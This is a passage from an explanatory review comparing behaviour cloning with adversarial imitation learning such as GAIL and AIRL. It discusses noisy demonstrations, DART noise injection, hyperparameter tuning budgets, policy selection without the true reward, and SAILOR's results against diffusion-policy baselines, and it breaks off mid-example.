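Pauses cause problems for BC however it picks its actions. Suppose a person waits 19 steps in some state and moves on the twentieth, so 95% of the recorded actions in that state are "stand still". A policy that takes the most likely action never moves. Toyer and colleagues' BC got stuck this way until they deleted the idle steps. A policy that samples its actions waits 20 steps on average, but about one wait in 20 lasts more than 60 steps. A policy trained with squared error averages the recorded actions, so it moves at 5% of normal speed. A policy with memory could learn how long to wait.

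### Why neither method removes errors by design

Both methods aim to reproduce the demonstrator, including its mistakes. Take a task with one state and two actions, where left is correct and the demonstrator slips and goes right 10% of the time. If the policy gives left a probability of q, its cross-entropy is

−0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)

The loss is lowest at q = 0.9, where it equals 0.33. A better policy with q = 0.99 has a higher loss, 0.47, so training pushes BC back towards the demonstrator's error rate.

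The adversarial reward has the same effect. Suppose the demonstrator goes left 90% of the time and slips right 10% of the time, while the learner goes left 99% of the time. With an ideal discriminator, the AIRL reward is ln(0.9/0.99) = −0.10 for left and ln(0.1/0.01) = 2.30 for right. GAIL's reward is also higher for right, at 2.40 compared with 0.65 for left. The learner gets more reward for going right until it does so 10% of the time, when both actions have the same reward.

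Taking the most likely action at test time removes the slips, since left is the more likely action in both trained policies. BC needs little data for this to work. With three recorded actions for a state, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single action. An adversarial policy can also take its most likely action, and Orsini and colleagues found that switching off the policy's randomness during evaluation improved adversarial learners' scores.

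The trick can fail when operators differ in skill. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, work out what a perfect adversarial learner would do with a mixture of good and poor demonstrations. If a share α of the data is good, the learned policy is

π(a | s) = w(s) π_good(a | s) + (1 − w(s)) π_poor(a | s)

w(s) = αρ_good(s) / (αρ_good(s) + (1 − α)ρ_poor(s))

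where ρ(s) is how often each group visits the state. (They print the weights with state-action frequencies, which can make the probabilities add up to more than 1.) BC with cross-entropy and unlimited data converges to the same policy, because the formula gives the frequency of each action in the recordings. An ideal version of either method therefore copies mixed skill in exactly the same way.

Suppose 60% of the data is good, but the poor operators visit a certain state nine times as often as the good ones. Then w is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 9), or 14%, so the most likely action in that state is probably a poor operator's, even though most of the recordings are good.

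*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) offers some evidence that BC copies its demonstrator's quality in practice. BC was trained on recordings from partly trained agents, with one trajectory for each MuJoCo task and ten for each Atari game. With little noise added to its actions, the cloned policy tended to perform about as well as the demonstrator did on average.

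### Human and machine demonstrations on the same tasks

Orsini and colleagues directly compared demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent and a human operator on Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated five-fingered hand. They had 11 subsampled trajectories from each source for opening a door and hammering a nail.

The source of the demonstrations changed which settings worked best. The AIRL reward worked better with demonstrations from a trained agent, while GAIL's −ln(1 − D) worked better with human demonstrations. Discriminators trained on human data needed more regularisation, smaller networks and lower learning rates. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to a person's idiosyncrasies than to a trained agent's.

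They attribute the change in the best reward to the distance that each reward minimises. With an ideal discriminator, AIRL's reward minimises the KL divergence from the learner to the demonstrator, which has no upper limit. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the learner's and demonstrator's occupancy measures with their average and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. A bounded distance should help when the learner cannot match the demonstrations exactly.

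That was the situation here, because the person decided when to stop and the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps. Suppose the person finishes after 150 steps and the learner spends the last 50 in states the person never visited. The KL divergence is then infinite, however good the first 150 steps were, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is only about 0.10. In practice, the discriminator might output 0.001 for the extra steps. Each one would then reduce the learner's return by 6.9 under the AIRL reward and by almost nothing under GAIL's.

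Removing the actions from the discriminator's input also helped with human data, although including them usually helped with the agent's demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues again suspect that the mismatch in length is the cause. A learner that has to fill 200 steps may make the same movement at a different speed, which takes it through similar states with different actions. A discriminator without actions does not penalise this difference. BC cannot leave out the actions, because it learns to predict them.

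Episode length could explain much of this, and human inconsistency may have played only a small part. On the door task, the person may also have stopped just before the door was fully open, when the reward is highest, and Orsini and colleagues suspect that some hammer demonstrations failed. They also caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions.

The experiment used BC only to pretrain adversarial learners, so it doesn't show which method works better with human data. But it suggests that BC could look good in a comparison on human recordings simply because the adversarial learner used the AIRL reward.

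### When noise helps behaviour cloning

When a demonstrator slips, one recorded action is wrong, but the slip also takes them off course, and their next few actions show how to recover. BC otherwise has few such examples to learn from. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) records the recoveries without the wrong actions by adding noise after the demonstrator has chosen what to do.

Suppose the operator steers by 0.30 and the program adds 0.10. The robot turns by 0.40 and drifts, but the program records the operator's 0.30. The operator then corrects the drift, and the correction becomes part of the training data. If the operator had steered by 0.40 by mistake, the program would have recorded 0.40 as the right action.

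The noise should resemble the mistakes that the cloned policy will make, which nobody knows before training it. DART therefore works in rounds:

1. The operator records some demonstrations, and BC trains on them.
2. The program measures how far the cloned policy's actions are from the operator's, in each direction.
3. It sets the noise to the same pattern, scaled to a guess at the final policy's error, and the operator records more demonstrations.

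Laskey and colleagues tested DART on Walker, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, keeping 50 state-action pairs per demonstration as Ho and Ermon did. DART matched DAgger, a method in which the demonstrator supplies actions for the states the learner reaches, on all four tasks. Plain BC performed worse on Walker and Humanoid. On Humanoid, the injected noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5%. Noise of a fixed size in every direction worked poorly, so the benefit depends on choosing the noise well.

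They also had four people teach a Toyota robot to reach a mustard bottle behind other objects. Each policy trained on 40 demonstrations, the first ten without noise. BC succeeded in 49% of trials, compared with 79% for DART when the noise variance was set to three times the measured error and 72% at a higher setting. If each person's policy had 20 trials, DART's lead at the lower setting is 30 ± 14 percentage points. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher setting may have been too much noise for the operators, but with that many trials the difference between 79% and 72% could be due to chance.

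DART gives BC some of the off-course experience that an adversarial learner gets by practising. DART requires control over how the demonstrations are collected, so it can't improve existing recordings. Laskey and colleagues expect no gain from it if the policy can represent the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data. They did not compare DART with an adversarial method. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) applies a related idea to AIRL, adding noise to the learner's actions so the reward model trains on a wider range of states.

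### Noise in the actions and noise in the world

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, separated the two effects of a demonstrator's mistake. They trained BC on scripted demonstrations with either "policy noise", which changes the recorded action, or "system noise", which disturbs only what happens next. DART's injected noise acts like system noise. The tasks were steering a point around an obstacle and robomimic's Square task. They set the noise levels so that the demonstrator visited the same range of states under both kinds of noise.

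System noise in the recordings generally improved BC, although too much of it lowered success on Square. When BC had many demonstrations (1,000 for the point and 200 for Square), policy noise was only moderately worse than matched system noise, and small amounts of policy noise helped. Policy noise did much more harm with 10 and 50 demonstrations, because BC had too few examples to average out the errors. On the obstacle task, adding some system noise made BC much less sensitive to policy noise.

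A formula in the same paper helps explain why the amount of data matters. Suppose the system noise has standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions, and BC can handle any state within ε of a recorded one in every dimension. After one step from the same starting state, the chance that at least one of N recordings is close enough is

1 − (1 − erf(ε / 2σ)ᵈ)ᴺ

where erf is the standard error function. With three dimensions and ε equal to σ, ten recordings give a chance of 78%. Doubling the noise reduces this to 19%. With 100 recordings, doubling the noise reduces the chance only from nearly 100% to 88%. (The formula is strictly an upper limit, because all N comparisons involve the same learner's state and are not independent.)

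Belkhale and colleagues also measured robomimic's human recordings. Action variance in the table is how much the recorded actions differ between similar states.

| Recordings | Square: success | Steps | Action variance | Can: success | Steps | Action variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skilled operator | 58% | 150 | 0.073 | 96% | 115 | 0.051 |
| Best pair | 36% | 190 | 0.062 | 56% | 140 | 0.066 |
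| Middle pair | 12% | 250 | 0.099 | 40% | 180 | 0.079 |
| Worst pair | 2% | 350 | 0.061 | 22% | 300 | 0.063 |

BC's success falls steadily as the demonstrations get longer, but action variance doesn't predict it well. On Square, the worst pair had the lowest variance. Belkhale and colleagues noticed that these operators used very different approaches, such as grasping different parts of the nut, which a measure based on single actions may miss. The skilled operator also supplied twice as many demonstrations as each pair, so that row differs in quantity as well as quality. Training details also matter, since robomimic's own BC reached 22% on the worst pair's Square recordings, against 2% here.

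### Experiments that include both methods

Tangkaratt and colleagues trained both BC and GAIL on demonstrations with varying amounts of noise, using PyBullet versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Ant. They saved six versions of a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of training. They took 10,000 state-action pairs from the best version and added up to 7,500 from the other five, so poor pairs made up 0% to 43% of the data. The number of good pairs stayed the same, so any drop in performance comes from the poor data, not a shortage of good data.

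This is mixed-skill noise, and it was severe. On HalfCheetah, the best agent earned a return of 2,500 and the other five averaged 180. If all episodes were the same length, a learner that perfectly matched the noisiest mixture would earn about 1,500, or 60% of the best agent's return.

GAIL was among the best methods with little or no noise but got worse as the noise increased. The performance of RIL-Co, the paper's new method, declined less. RIL-Co trains two discriminators, each of which selects suspect demonstrations to use as bad examples when training the other.

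The paper is inconsistent about BC. According to the main text, BC did not perform well, but according to an appendix, all methods except two others performed comparably at low noise. BC may therefore have matched GAIL on clean data, but the scores appear only in graphs, so a reader can't check this against a fixed margin. The comparison was also uneven. BC minimised squared error with no regularisation and one stated learning rate, while Tangkaratt and colleagues made sure that most of the other methods worked well on clean data. The adversarial methods also trained for 20 million steps in the environment. Weight decay, which made BC work in Li and colleagues' experiments, might have helped here too, since an unregularised network can easily fit the poor pairs.

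*Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tests adversarial methods on demonstrations with random action noise. With 100 demonstrations, raising the noise scale from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered the scores of a regularised relative of AIRL by 2% to 16% on four robots, although the drop on Walker2D is uncertain because scores varied so much between runs. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can evidently tolerate this kind of noise when it has plenty of data. BC with squared error might too, because random errors that average zero tend to cancel out, but the paper tests BC only on clean demonstrations.

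Work on offline methods often leaves out methods that interact with the environment, such as adversarial IRL. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, excludes them and compares its method with several forms of BC. Two other papers include both BC and adversarial methods. *Skill Disentanglement for Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2023) uses BC, GAIL and AIRL as baselines, and notes that all three assume clean, optimal demonstrations. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) uses a diffusion model to clean up the demonstrations before training either BC or GAIL on them. Both papers aim to show the value of a new method, which gives little reason to tune plain BC.

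Some robustness tests add noise when the trained policy runs, which is a different problem from noisy demonstrators. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022), motor noise reduced GAIL's return on Walker2D from 3,847 to 608, while BC's fell from 153 to 55. BC had already failed without noise, so these figures are weak evidence of how a working cloned policy would cope.

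## Does tuning effort explain the results?

Researchers who introduce an adversarial method have much more reason to tune it carefully than to tune the BC baseline. Ho and Ermon (2016) described no search over BC's settings, and some later papers gave BC a single learning rate or a penalty strength chosen for a competing method. If uneven tuning explains the adversarial methods' lead, tuning both equally well should remove it.

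Tuning explains a good part of the disagreement. It can change both methods' scores by as much as the gaps in dispute. In one large study with whole trajectories, BC and an adversarial method both came close to the demonstrator on almost all of nine tasks after the experimenters tuned each method for each task. However, they chose the best settings using the true reward. Equal tuning effort has also not always closed the gap. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 2023 comparison with five trajectories, BC remained far behind GAIL after 30 tuning trials per method.

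### How much tuning adversarial imitation needs

Orsini and colleagues built more than 50 design choices into one program, from the reinforcement learning algorithm to the width of the discriminator, and trained over 500,000 agents. They used ten tasks, five with running or hopping robots and five with the Adroit hand. Each task had 11 subsampled trajectories. They first drew about 12,000 random settings per task from wide ranges. They then dropped the options that clearly did badly and drew about 25,000 more per task from the narrower ranges.

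The published percentiles show how an adversarial learner's score depends on the number of settings tried. The 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles correspond to budgets of about 7, 13 and 69 random settings, respectively. The table gives normalised scores at the end of training.

| Robot | Wide search, 7 settings | 13 | 69 | Narrowed search, 7 settings | 13 | 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
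| HalfCheetah | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Walker2D | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Ant | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.01 |

An experimenter who tried seven settings from the wide search would probably report that adversarial imitation fails on Ant, but after trying 69 would report that it nearly matches the demonstrator. Many published differences between BC and GAIL are smaller than the gap between those two results.

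On the first four robots, seven settings from the narrowed ranges do about as well as 69 from the wide ones, so narrowing the ranges cut the number of trials needed roughly tenfold. The narrowed ranges were based on the 120,000 agents trained in the first search. They exclude PPO, which learned much more slowly than the algorithms that reuse old experience, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.997. Giving every method 30 trials therefore equalises only part of the tuning effort, because someone also had to choose the ranges.

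Papers seldom discuss some of the most influential choices, such as observation normalisation. This rescales each input to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a robot's speeds don't outweigh its joint angles just because they are larger numbers. The program can compute the mean and deviation once from the demonstrations or keep updating them from the learner's own experience. Orsini and colleagues found that the choice of normalisation often mattered much more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm. Normalising could raise or lower the score, and the best version differed from task to task.

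The choice of reward also affected performance. With absorbing states and machine demonstrations, ln D performed nearly as well as the AIRL reward, while GAIL's −ln(1 − D) did worse on Humanoid and on an in-hand pen-turning task. A fourth reward, FAIRL, did far worse than the others. Its formula is −h × eʰ, where h is the AIRL reward, so it gives −19.8 at D = 0.9 and −455 at D = 0.99. Orsini and colleagues suspect that these huge values cause its poor performance.

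The discriminator's learning rate matters more when the discriminator is not regularised. Without a regulariser, the discriminator did best at a learning rate of one in a million, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. The rate mattered much less with weight decay, with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), or with spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply each layer's output can change. An experimenter who fixed the rate at one in 10,000 and then tried regularisers one by one might conclude that the discriminator needs one. Tuning both together shows that a regulariser adds little or nothing on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant. It helps on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where spectral normalisation did best overall and weight decay and dropout were only slightly behind.

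Whether GAIL works can depend on the loss function used to train its value network. *Observations and Implementation Tricks for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that GAIL stayed below a return of 1,000 on Hopper with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less than squared error does. GAIL did not have this problem with squared error. A research group using the Huber loss could easily have reported that BC outperformed GAIL.

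Once one group has run a hyperparameter search, others can reuse the result. Orsini and colleagues combined the best value of each hyperparameter and ran that combination on all ten tasks with 30 random seeds, adjusting only the discriminator's learning rate and the normalisation for each task. Its performance was very competitive. An adversarial learner therefore needs much less tuning today than it did in 2016, if the new task resembles these ten.

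These experiments use BC only for pretraining, which brought little gain, and never test it on its own. The study is good evidence of how much tuning adversarial imitation needs, but not evidence that BC performs as well.

### What tuning does for behaviour cloning

BC has fewer settings than adversarial methods, but they can change its score just as much. Li and colleagues brought it level with ValueDICE mainly by adding weight decay. In the ten-trajectory experiment in *Observations and Implementation Tricks for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a penalty of 0.01 on the squared weights roughly preserved the score BC reached early in training. The penalty made less difference with 20 trajectories, as one would expect if overfitting caused the later drop. The experiment includes no adversarial learner, so it shows only that an untuned BC baseline can fall well short of a tuned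 one.

In the same experiment, the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions on evaluation data became extremely low. A Gaussian policy's log-probability can fall sharply even if its mean action doesn't change. Suppose the mean action misses a held-out torque by 0.2. If the policy's standard deviation is 0.1, the cross-entropy (negative log-probability) for that torque is 0.62. If further training shrinks the standard deviation to 0.02 and leaves the mean unchanged, the cross-entropy rises to 47, but a robot that always executes the mean action would move exactly as before. In the experiment, the return fell as well, so overconfidence cannot have been the only problem.

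The best network size depends on the data. Orsini and colleagues found that the size of an adversarial learner's policy network did not matter much on the hand and locomotion tasks. But on simulated manipulation tasks with human-like demonstrations, Park and Levine found that BC's success kept rising up to networks of about half a billion parameters, even though the input was a list of positions and angles instead of camera images. They say a typical network for older benchmarks with machine-made data has about half a million parameters.

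This need for large networks may come partly from flow matching. Another kind of policy converts groups of actions into discrete tokens and then predicts the tokens one after another. Small networks trained this way did better than small flow networks, but they also improved with size. A baseline network that is large enough for Hopper may therefore be much too small for human demonstrations, and tuning the learning rate would not reveal this.

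Input scaling affects BC as it affects adversarial learners. Park and Levine trained policies on four versions of the same inputs that differed only in scale. In one version, they put every input on the same range and then multiplied the position coordinates by ten. Training and validation losses were almost indistinguishable across the four versions, but success rates differed substantially, even with an unlimited supply of new demonstrations. Park and Levine think the scale changes which inputs a network relies on in unfamiliar states. An experimenter who tunes BC by its loss would miss the difference in success rates.

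### Why the lowest validation loss can be the wrong place to stop

A BC training run produces a series of saved policies, and someone has to choose one. Robomimic's results had already cast doubt on the textbook rule of keeping the policy with the lowest validation loss (the loss on held-out demonstrations). Park and Levine tested the rule in October 2026 using scripted demonstrations that they fully controlled.

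The researchers' scripts imitate several features of human data. Each demonstration follows a smooth path that depends on an earlier plan, strategies vary between demonstrations, and the script occasionally makes a mistake and recovers. The researchers trained flow-based policies on 30,000 demonstrations of one task and 10,000 of another. On both tasks, the success rate generally held steady or kept rising after the validation loss began to increase.

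A policy's held-out loss can rise without its success rate falling. Suppose the demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left or the right equally often. An early policy gives each side a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 0.69 on every held-out demonstration. A later policy has memorised irrelevant details of the recordings and gives one side a probability of 0.99. It agrees with the demonstrator on half of the held-out demonstrations, so its average loss is (0.01 + 4.61)/2, or 2.31. By the textbook rule of comparing held-out loss, the early policy is much better, but both policies get past the obstacle every time.

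Park and Levine tested some explanations but do not claim to know the full cause. The flow loss scores the intermediate steps by which the network turns noise into an action, so it might be a poor measure of the finished action. The squared error of the finished actions followed success more closely, but it still levelled off while success kept rising, so switching measures would only partly solve the problem. They also suggest, with only indirect support, that an overfitted policy stays close to the nearest recorded movement, which could keep the robot out of unfamiliar states.

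They also found that training on more demonstrations can slightly lower success. They compared 10,000 demonstrations with 50,000 on one task and with 30,000 on another, always drawing from the same scripted source. The drop was statistically significant over four independently drawn datasets of each size, and it remained when they made the networks four times as large, with about 540 million parameters. Earlier reports of this kind came from driving and robotics data, where a larger collection might also have been a different mixture. That cannot explain the drop here because the source was the same.

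Stopping BC at its lowest validation loss can understate what it achieves. On tasks where this happens, a paper that stopped BC early but trained GAIL to the end would report a gap caused partly by the stopping rule. GAIL has no equivalent rule, and most of the comparisons train it for a fixed number of steps. Training BC for too long is also possible on the running robots, where BC without a weight penalty got worse with more training.

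The size of this bias in published comparisons is unknown. Park and Levine studied flow-based policies, which differ from the older BC baselines. They ran their experiments entirely in simulation, mostly with two random seeds per setting. The experiments included no adversarial learner, so they cannot show that BC would have matched one.

### Choosing settings without the reward

Most papers on imitation avoid the validation problem by choosing the setting with the highest true return. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, by Léonard Hussenot and colleagues, objects that a person who could measure the true reward would not need imitation, since reinforcement learning could use that reward directly. A robot's owner may be able to judge success by watching, but that is slow and may be too expensive for hundreds of policies.

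Hussenot and colleagues compared BC, an adversarial method close to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, and PWIL on nine tasks. They used 11 whole trajectories for each of the five running and hopping robots and 20 for each of four hand tasks, plus five more per task for validation. They did not subsample the trajectories because doing so has little practical justification. For each method and task, they trained 100 random hyperparameter settings with five seeds. They then simulated 100 practitioners, each of whom saw only 25 of the settings and picked one.

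The hyperparameter search was reasonably even between the two methods. It varied eight hyperparameters for BC, including weight decay, dropout, network size and input normalisation, and ten for the adversarial method. BC trained for 60,000 updates according to the main text, though an appendix table gives 6,000. The adversarial method trained for a million environment steps.

When the practitioners selected policies by true return and could choose partly trained ones, all three methods reached about the demonstrator's level or better on almost all nine tasks. This is some of the better evidence that well-tuned BC can match an adversarial method on a moderate number of complete recordings. The scores appear in bar charts, so readers cannot check the match against a fixed margin such as 5%.

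By contrast, Arulkumaran and Lillrank's tuned BC was far behind GAIL on three of four robots with ten whole trajectories. Hussenot and colleagues tuned for each task separately and could choose among 20 saved policies from each run, while Arulkumaran and Lillrank looked for one setting that worked on all four robots. The demonstrators differed too, so tuning may not be the whole reason. Hussenot and colleagues also chose settings on some tasks and applied them to another, and BC's settings transferred better than those of the adversarial method. This is some evidence against blaming the shared setting, which should have hurt GAIL at least as much as BC unless the way Arulkumaran and Lillrank chose it was especially bad for BC.

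Picking by true return also inflates the scores, as in robomimic, because each practitioner chose the best of 500 candidates (20 saved policies from each of 25 settings). On the pen task, the chosen BC policy performed significantly better than the demonstrator. Hussenot and colleagues attribute this to the selection process.

They tried four kinds of substitute for the true return.

| Substitute | What it measures | Must the policy run? | How well it chose |
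|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference from the demonstrator's actions in recorded states | No | Worse than state distance, but at least 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases |
| State distance | How far the learner's states are from the demonstrator's as a group | Yes | Best for all three methods |
| Familiarity score | How well a network trained on the demonstrator's states copes with the learner's | Yes | Good on the running robots, weaker on the hand tasks |
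| Learned return | The total of the imitation method's own reward | Yes | Usually worse than action error |

State distance here is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the learner's states would have to move to match the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator's states are 0, 1 and 2 and the learner's are 0, 1 and 5, only one state has to move, by 3, so the average over the three states is 1. Hussenot and colleagues first rescale every state variable to a standard deviation of 1, so that no variable dominates the distance. When they used this measure to choose both the method and its settings, the returns were similar to the demonstrator's on both groups of tasks.

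The learned return is a poor criterion for tuning adversarial imitation because the discriminator keeps changing. A learner with a high reward may be imitating well, or its discriminator may be poor. Rewards from two training runs are also hard to compare because each run has its own discriminator. Behaviour cloning has no learned reward to use for tuning.

On the hand tasks, all three methods, including BC and the adversarial method, scored much lower when practitioners had to rely on substitutes for the true reward. Tuning by return can therefore make a method look considerably better than it would be for someone who has only recordings.

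Using action error to compare BC with a method such as GAIL in effect decides the result in BC's favour, because action error is the quantity that BC minimises. When Hussenot and colleagues used action error to choose among the three methods, the result was about as good as BC's, even on tasks where another method was better. The policies with the lowest action error all came from BC, although they were clearly not the best policies.

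The blog post *Observations and Implementation Tricks for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives another example of the mismatch. It compares two ways of training the policy in IQ-Learn, a method that learns a value function from the demonstrations. One had a lower action error and a higher log-probability than the other, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower return.

Work on methods that learn from states alone found a similar sensitivity. *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching* (2022) selected policies without the true reward, using measures such as the policy's loss, the estimated reward, or an estimated divergence from the demonstrator. Under this selection, returns varied widely for the two adversarial methods it tested, OPOLO and F-IRL. FORM, a non-adversarial method, was steadier but generally scored lower with one or two trajectories. BC needs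 recorded actions, so it falls outside this setting, and the result doesn't show how it compares with the adversarial methods.

Choosing a policy without running the robot is still a research topic. *RACE* (2026), for example, proposes a score for picking among a policy's saved versions without trial runs.

### What would an equal tuning budget be?

The simplest rule is to try the same number of settings for each method, as Arulkumaran and Lillrank did. This suits a user who wants to know which method is easier to get working in a few attempts. But the result depends on the ranges searched, and a range can reflect years of earlier work. Anyone who tunes an adversarial method can now draw on results from the 500,000 agents that Orsini and colleagues trained. Hussenot and colleagues trained about 4,500 BC agents, which is more than most studies but under 1% of that number.

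Equal computing time usually favours BC because it trains faster. In Arulkumaran and Lillrank's 2021 preprint, BC could have tried almost 3,000 settings on Hopper in the time GAIL took for 20. But extra trials soon improve scores less. On Ant, going from 13 to 69 settings in the narrowed search raised the adversarial score only from 0.99 to 1.07. BC probably also gains less from each extra trial, and a search over thousands of BC policies would increasingly select ones that scored well by luck. BC's speed advantage also shrinks if it needs a network of half a billion parameters.

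Environment steps are harder to equalise because BC uses none in training but may use many in tuning. The table uses figures from Hussenot and colleagues to count these steps. It assumes that one practitioner tries 25 settings, saves 20 policies per setting, and runs episodes of 1,000 steps.

| | BC | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0 | 25 million |
| Steps to score every saved policy by true return (50 episodes each) | 25 million | 25 million |
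| Steps to score every saved policy by state distance (10 episodes each) | 5 million | 5 million |
| Steps to score every saved policy by action error | 0 | 0 |

BC tuned by true return used as many environment steps as the adversarial method needed for training. Papers seldom count these tuning steps, so a BC policy may seem to have needed only recordings, even though its settings were chosen using thousands of trial episodes. If no environment steps are available, BC must be tuned by action error or another measure computed on the recordings, and an adversarial method of this kind cannot train.

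If the total number of environment steps were fixed, each method would have to fit both training and the selection of settings within it. With one million steps, BC could test 100 settings for ten episodes each. The adversarial method could complete only one run, with no steps left to evaluate it, so its user would have to rely on published defaults. That would be reasonable on a task close to those that Orsini and colleagues studied, but risky on a new robot.

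## Where does well-tuned behaviour cloning still lose?

With equal tuning budgets, BC fell far short of GAIL on all four of Arulkumaran and Lillrank's robots at five trajectories, and on HalfCheetah even at 25. Their BC policy was a small network that predicts one action at a time. On manipulation tasks seen through cameras, BC with more demonstrations and a more capable policy still lost to SAILOR, a 2025 method.

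### SAILOR against diffusion policies

*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (Jain, Mohta and colleagues, 2025) starts from a diffusion policy trained by BC and adds a way to correct its plans while the robot is operating. Each action takes five steps.

1. The diffusion policy receives the camera images and proposes the next eight actions.
2. The program draws 256 random corrections to this plan and feeds each corrected plan to a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change.
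3. A learned reward model scores the predicted situations by how much they resemble the demonstrations. A value estimate stands in for everything after the eighth action.
4. The program draws new corrections close to the best-scoring ones, for six rounds in all.
5. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, and the process starts again.

The program tries 1,536 imagined plans before the robot moves. It trains the world model and the reward model on the demonstrations and on 100,000 to 500,000 steps of the robot's own practice. It also periodically fine-tunes the diffusion policy on the corrected actions, which gradually builds the corrections into the policy.

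Jain and colleagues tested SAILOR on 12 simulated tasks, including three from robomimic, with three dataset sizes for each. The datasets ranged from a single demonstration of opening a door to 100 demonstrations. In every case, SAILOR had a higher success rate than the diffusion policy trained on the same demonstrations, and the gaps were particularly large when there were few demonstrations.

On three of the tasks, BC was also trained on up to 200 demonstrations, but its success rate levelled off at about 100, below SAILOR's. The paper describes this as five to ten times SAILOR's data. Compared with the smallest datasets it lists, 200 demonstrations is ten times as many for placing a cereal box in a bin, eight times as many for fitting a round tool into a slot, and four times as many for sorting bread and a can.

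BC used extra human effort, while SAILOR could practise for 500,000 steps on each of these three tasks. That is at least 1,250 episodes even on the longest task, or about 14 hours of movement per task for a physical robot taking ten actions per second.

### How SAILOR differs from GAIL and AIRL

SAILOR's reward model works as a discriminator, learning to score the demonstrator's situations above the learner's and training further as the learner improves. Its loss is the learner's average score minus the demonstrator's, plus a penalty on steep changes in the score, so it outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability D. The model has neither AIRL's shaping term nor its ln π(a | s) term.

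The larger difference is that GAIL and AIRL train a policy on the reward by trial and error, whereas SAILOR uses the reward mainly to choose among imagined plans. Jain and colleagues also tested a method much closer to GAIL, in which they trained a reward model with the same loss and let a reinforcement learning algorithm update the diffusion policy directly. This version did not match SAILOR even with five times as many practice steps.

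SAILOR also succeeded less often without its early practice with the uncorrected policy, demonstrations in the world model's training, or fine-tuning on corrected actions. Its win over BC therefore comes from a combination of parts, including a cloned policy, and is weak evidence of how AIRL alone would perform on these tasks.

### How strong was the BC baseline?

The diffusion policy is a stronger baseline than most of the BC policies in papers on adversarial imitation. It predicts several actions at once and can represent different ways of doing a task, and its image-processing layers were pretrained on a large photo collection. Its loss is the error in predicting the noise added to a recorded sequence of eight actions. Its optimiser, AdamW, normally includes weight decay, although the paper doesn't give the decay strength.

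The tuning was less even. Jain and colleagues list one value for each of BC's settings, but for SAILOR they recommend searching over three settings, whose ranges allow 60 combinations.

They also list a single training length for BC, 24,000 updates on batches of 256 examples, and don't mention choosing among saved policies. If they used that length throughout, and each cereal-box demonstration fitted within the task's limit of 150 steps, training made at least 2,000 passes over 20 demonstrations but only about 200 passes over 200 demonstrations. Park and Levine found that success could keep rising long after the validation loss had started to rise. Part of the plateau might therefore come from stopping too soon on the larger dataset, and this would be easy to check with a longer run.

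A more serious doubt concerns how the robot executed BC's plans. The policy predicted eight actions at a time, but the robot executed only the first, blended with earlier predictions for the same moment, before the policy predicted again. Jain and colleagues found that the blending helped considerably. However, in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) found that executing slightly more of each predicted sequence before replanning drastically raised success on robomimic's Tool Hang task. They trained their policies on 100 demonstrations and gave them exact object positions instead of images. A diffusion policy that executed all eight actions might have come closer to SAILOR, but nobody has reported that run on these 12 tasks.

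Each success rate comes from 150 episodes, 50 for each of three seeds. If a method's true rate were 50%, chance across episodes alone could shift the measured rate by about eight points in either direction. That error is too large to establish a match at a 5% margin, but it could not produce a consistent lead across 12 tasks and three dataset sizes.

The evidence for other recent wins over BC is weaker. The model-based adversarial method MB-AIL leads on Humanoid, but was run with only three seeds, and *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* gave BC very little data. SAILOR is stronger evidence because its BC baseline used a modern policy and was also tested with extra data.

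### How small errors can grow exponentially

More demonstrations help BC little if none of them covers the states the clone drifts into. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, even in a system that settles down if left alone.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. With one convenient choice of constants, each system has a state of two numbers, p and q, and two actions, u and v. A dash marks the value at the next step.

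System 1: p′ = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, and q′ = −0.6p + 0.2q + v

System 2: p′ = −0.9p + 0.6q + u, and q′ = 0.2q + v

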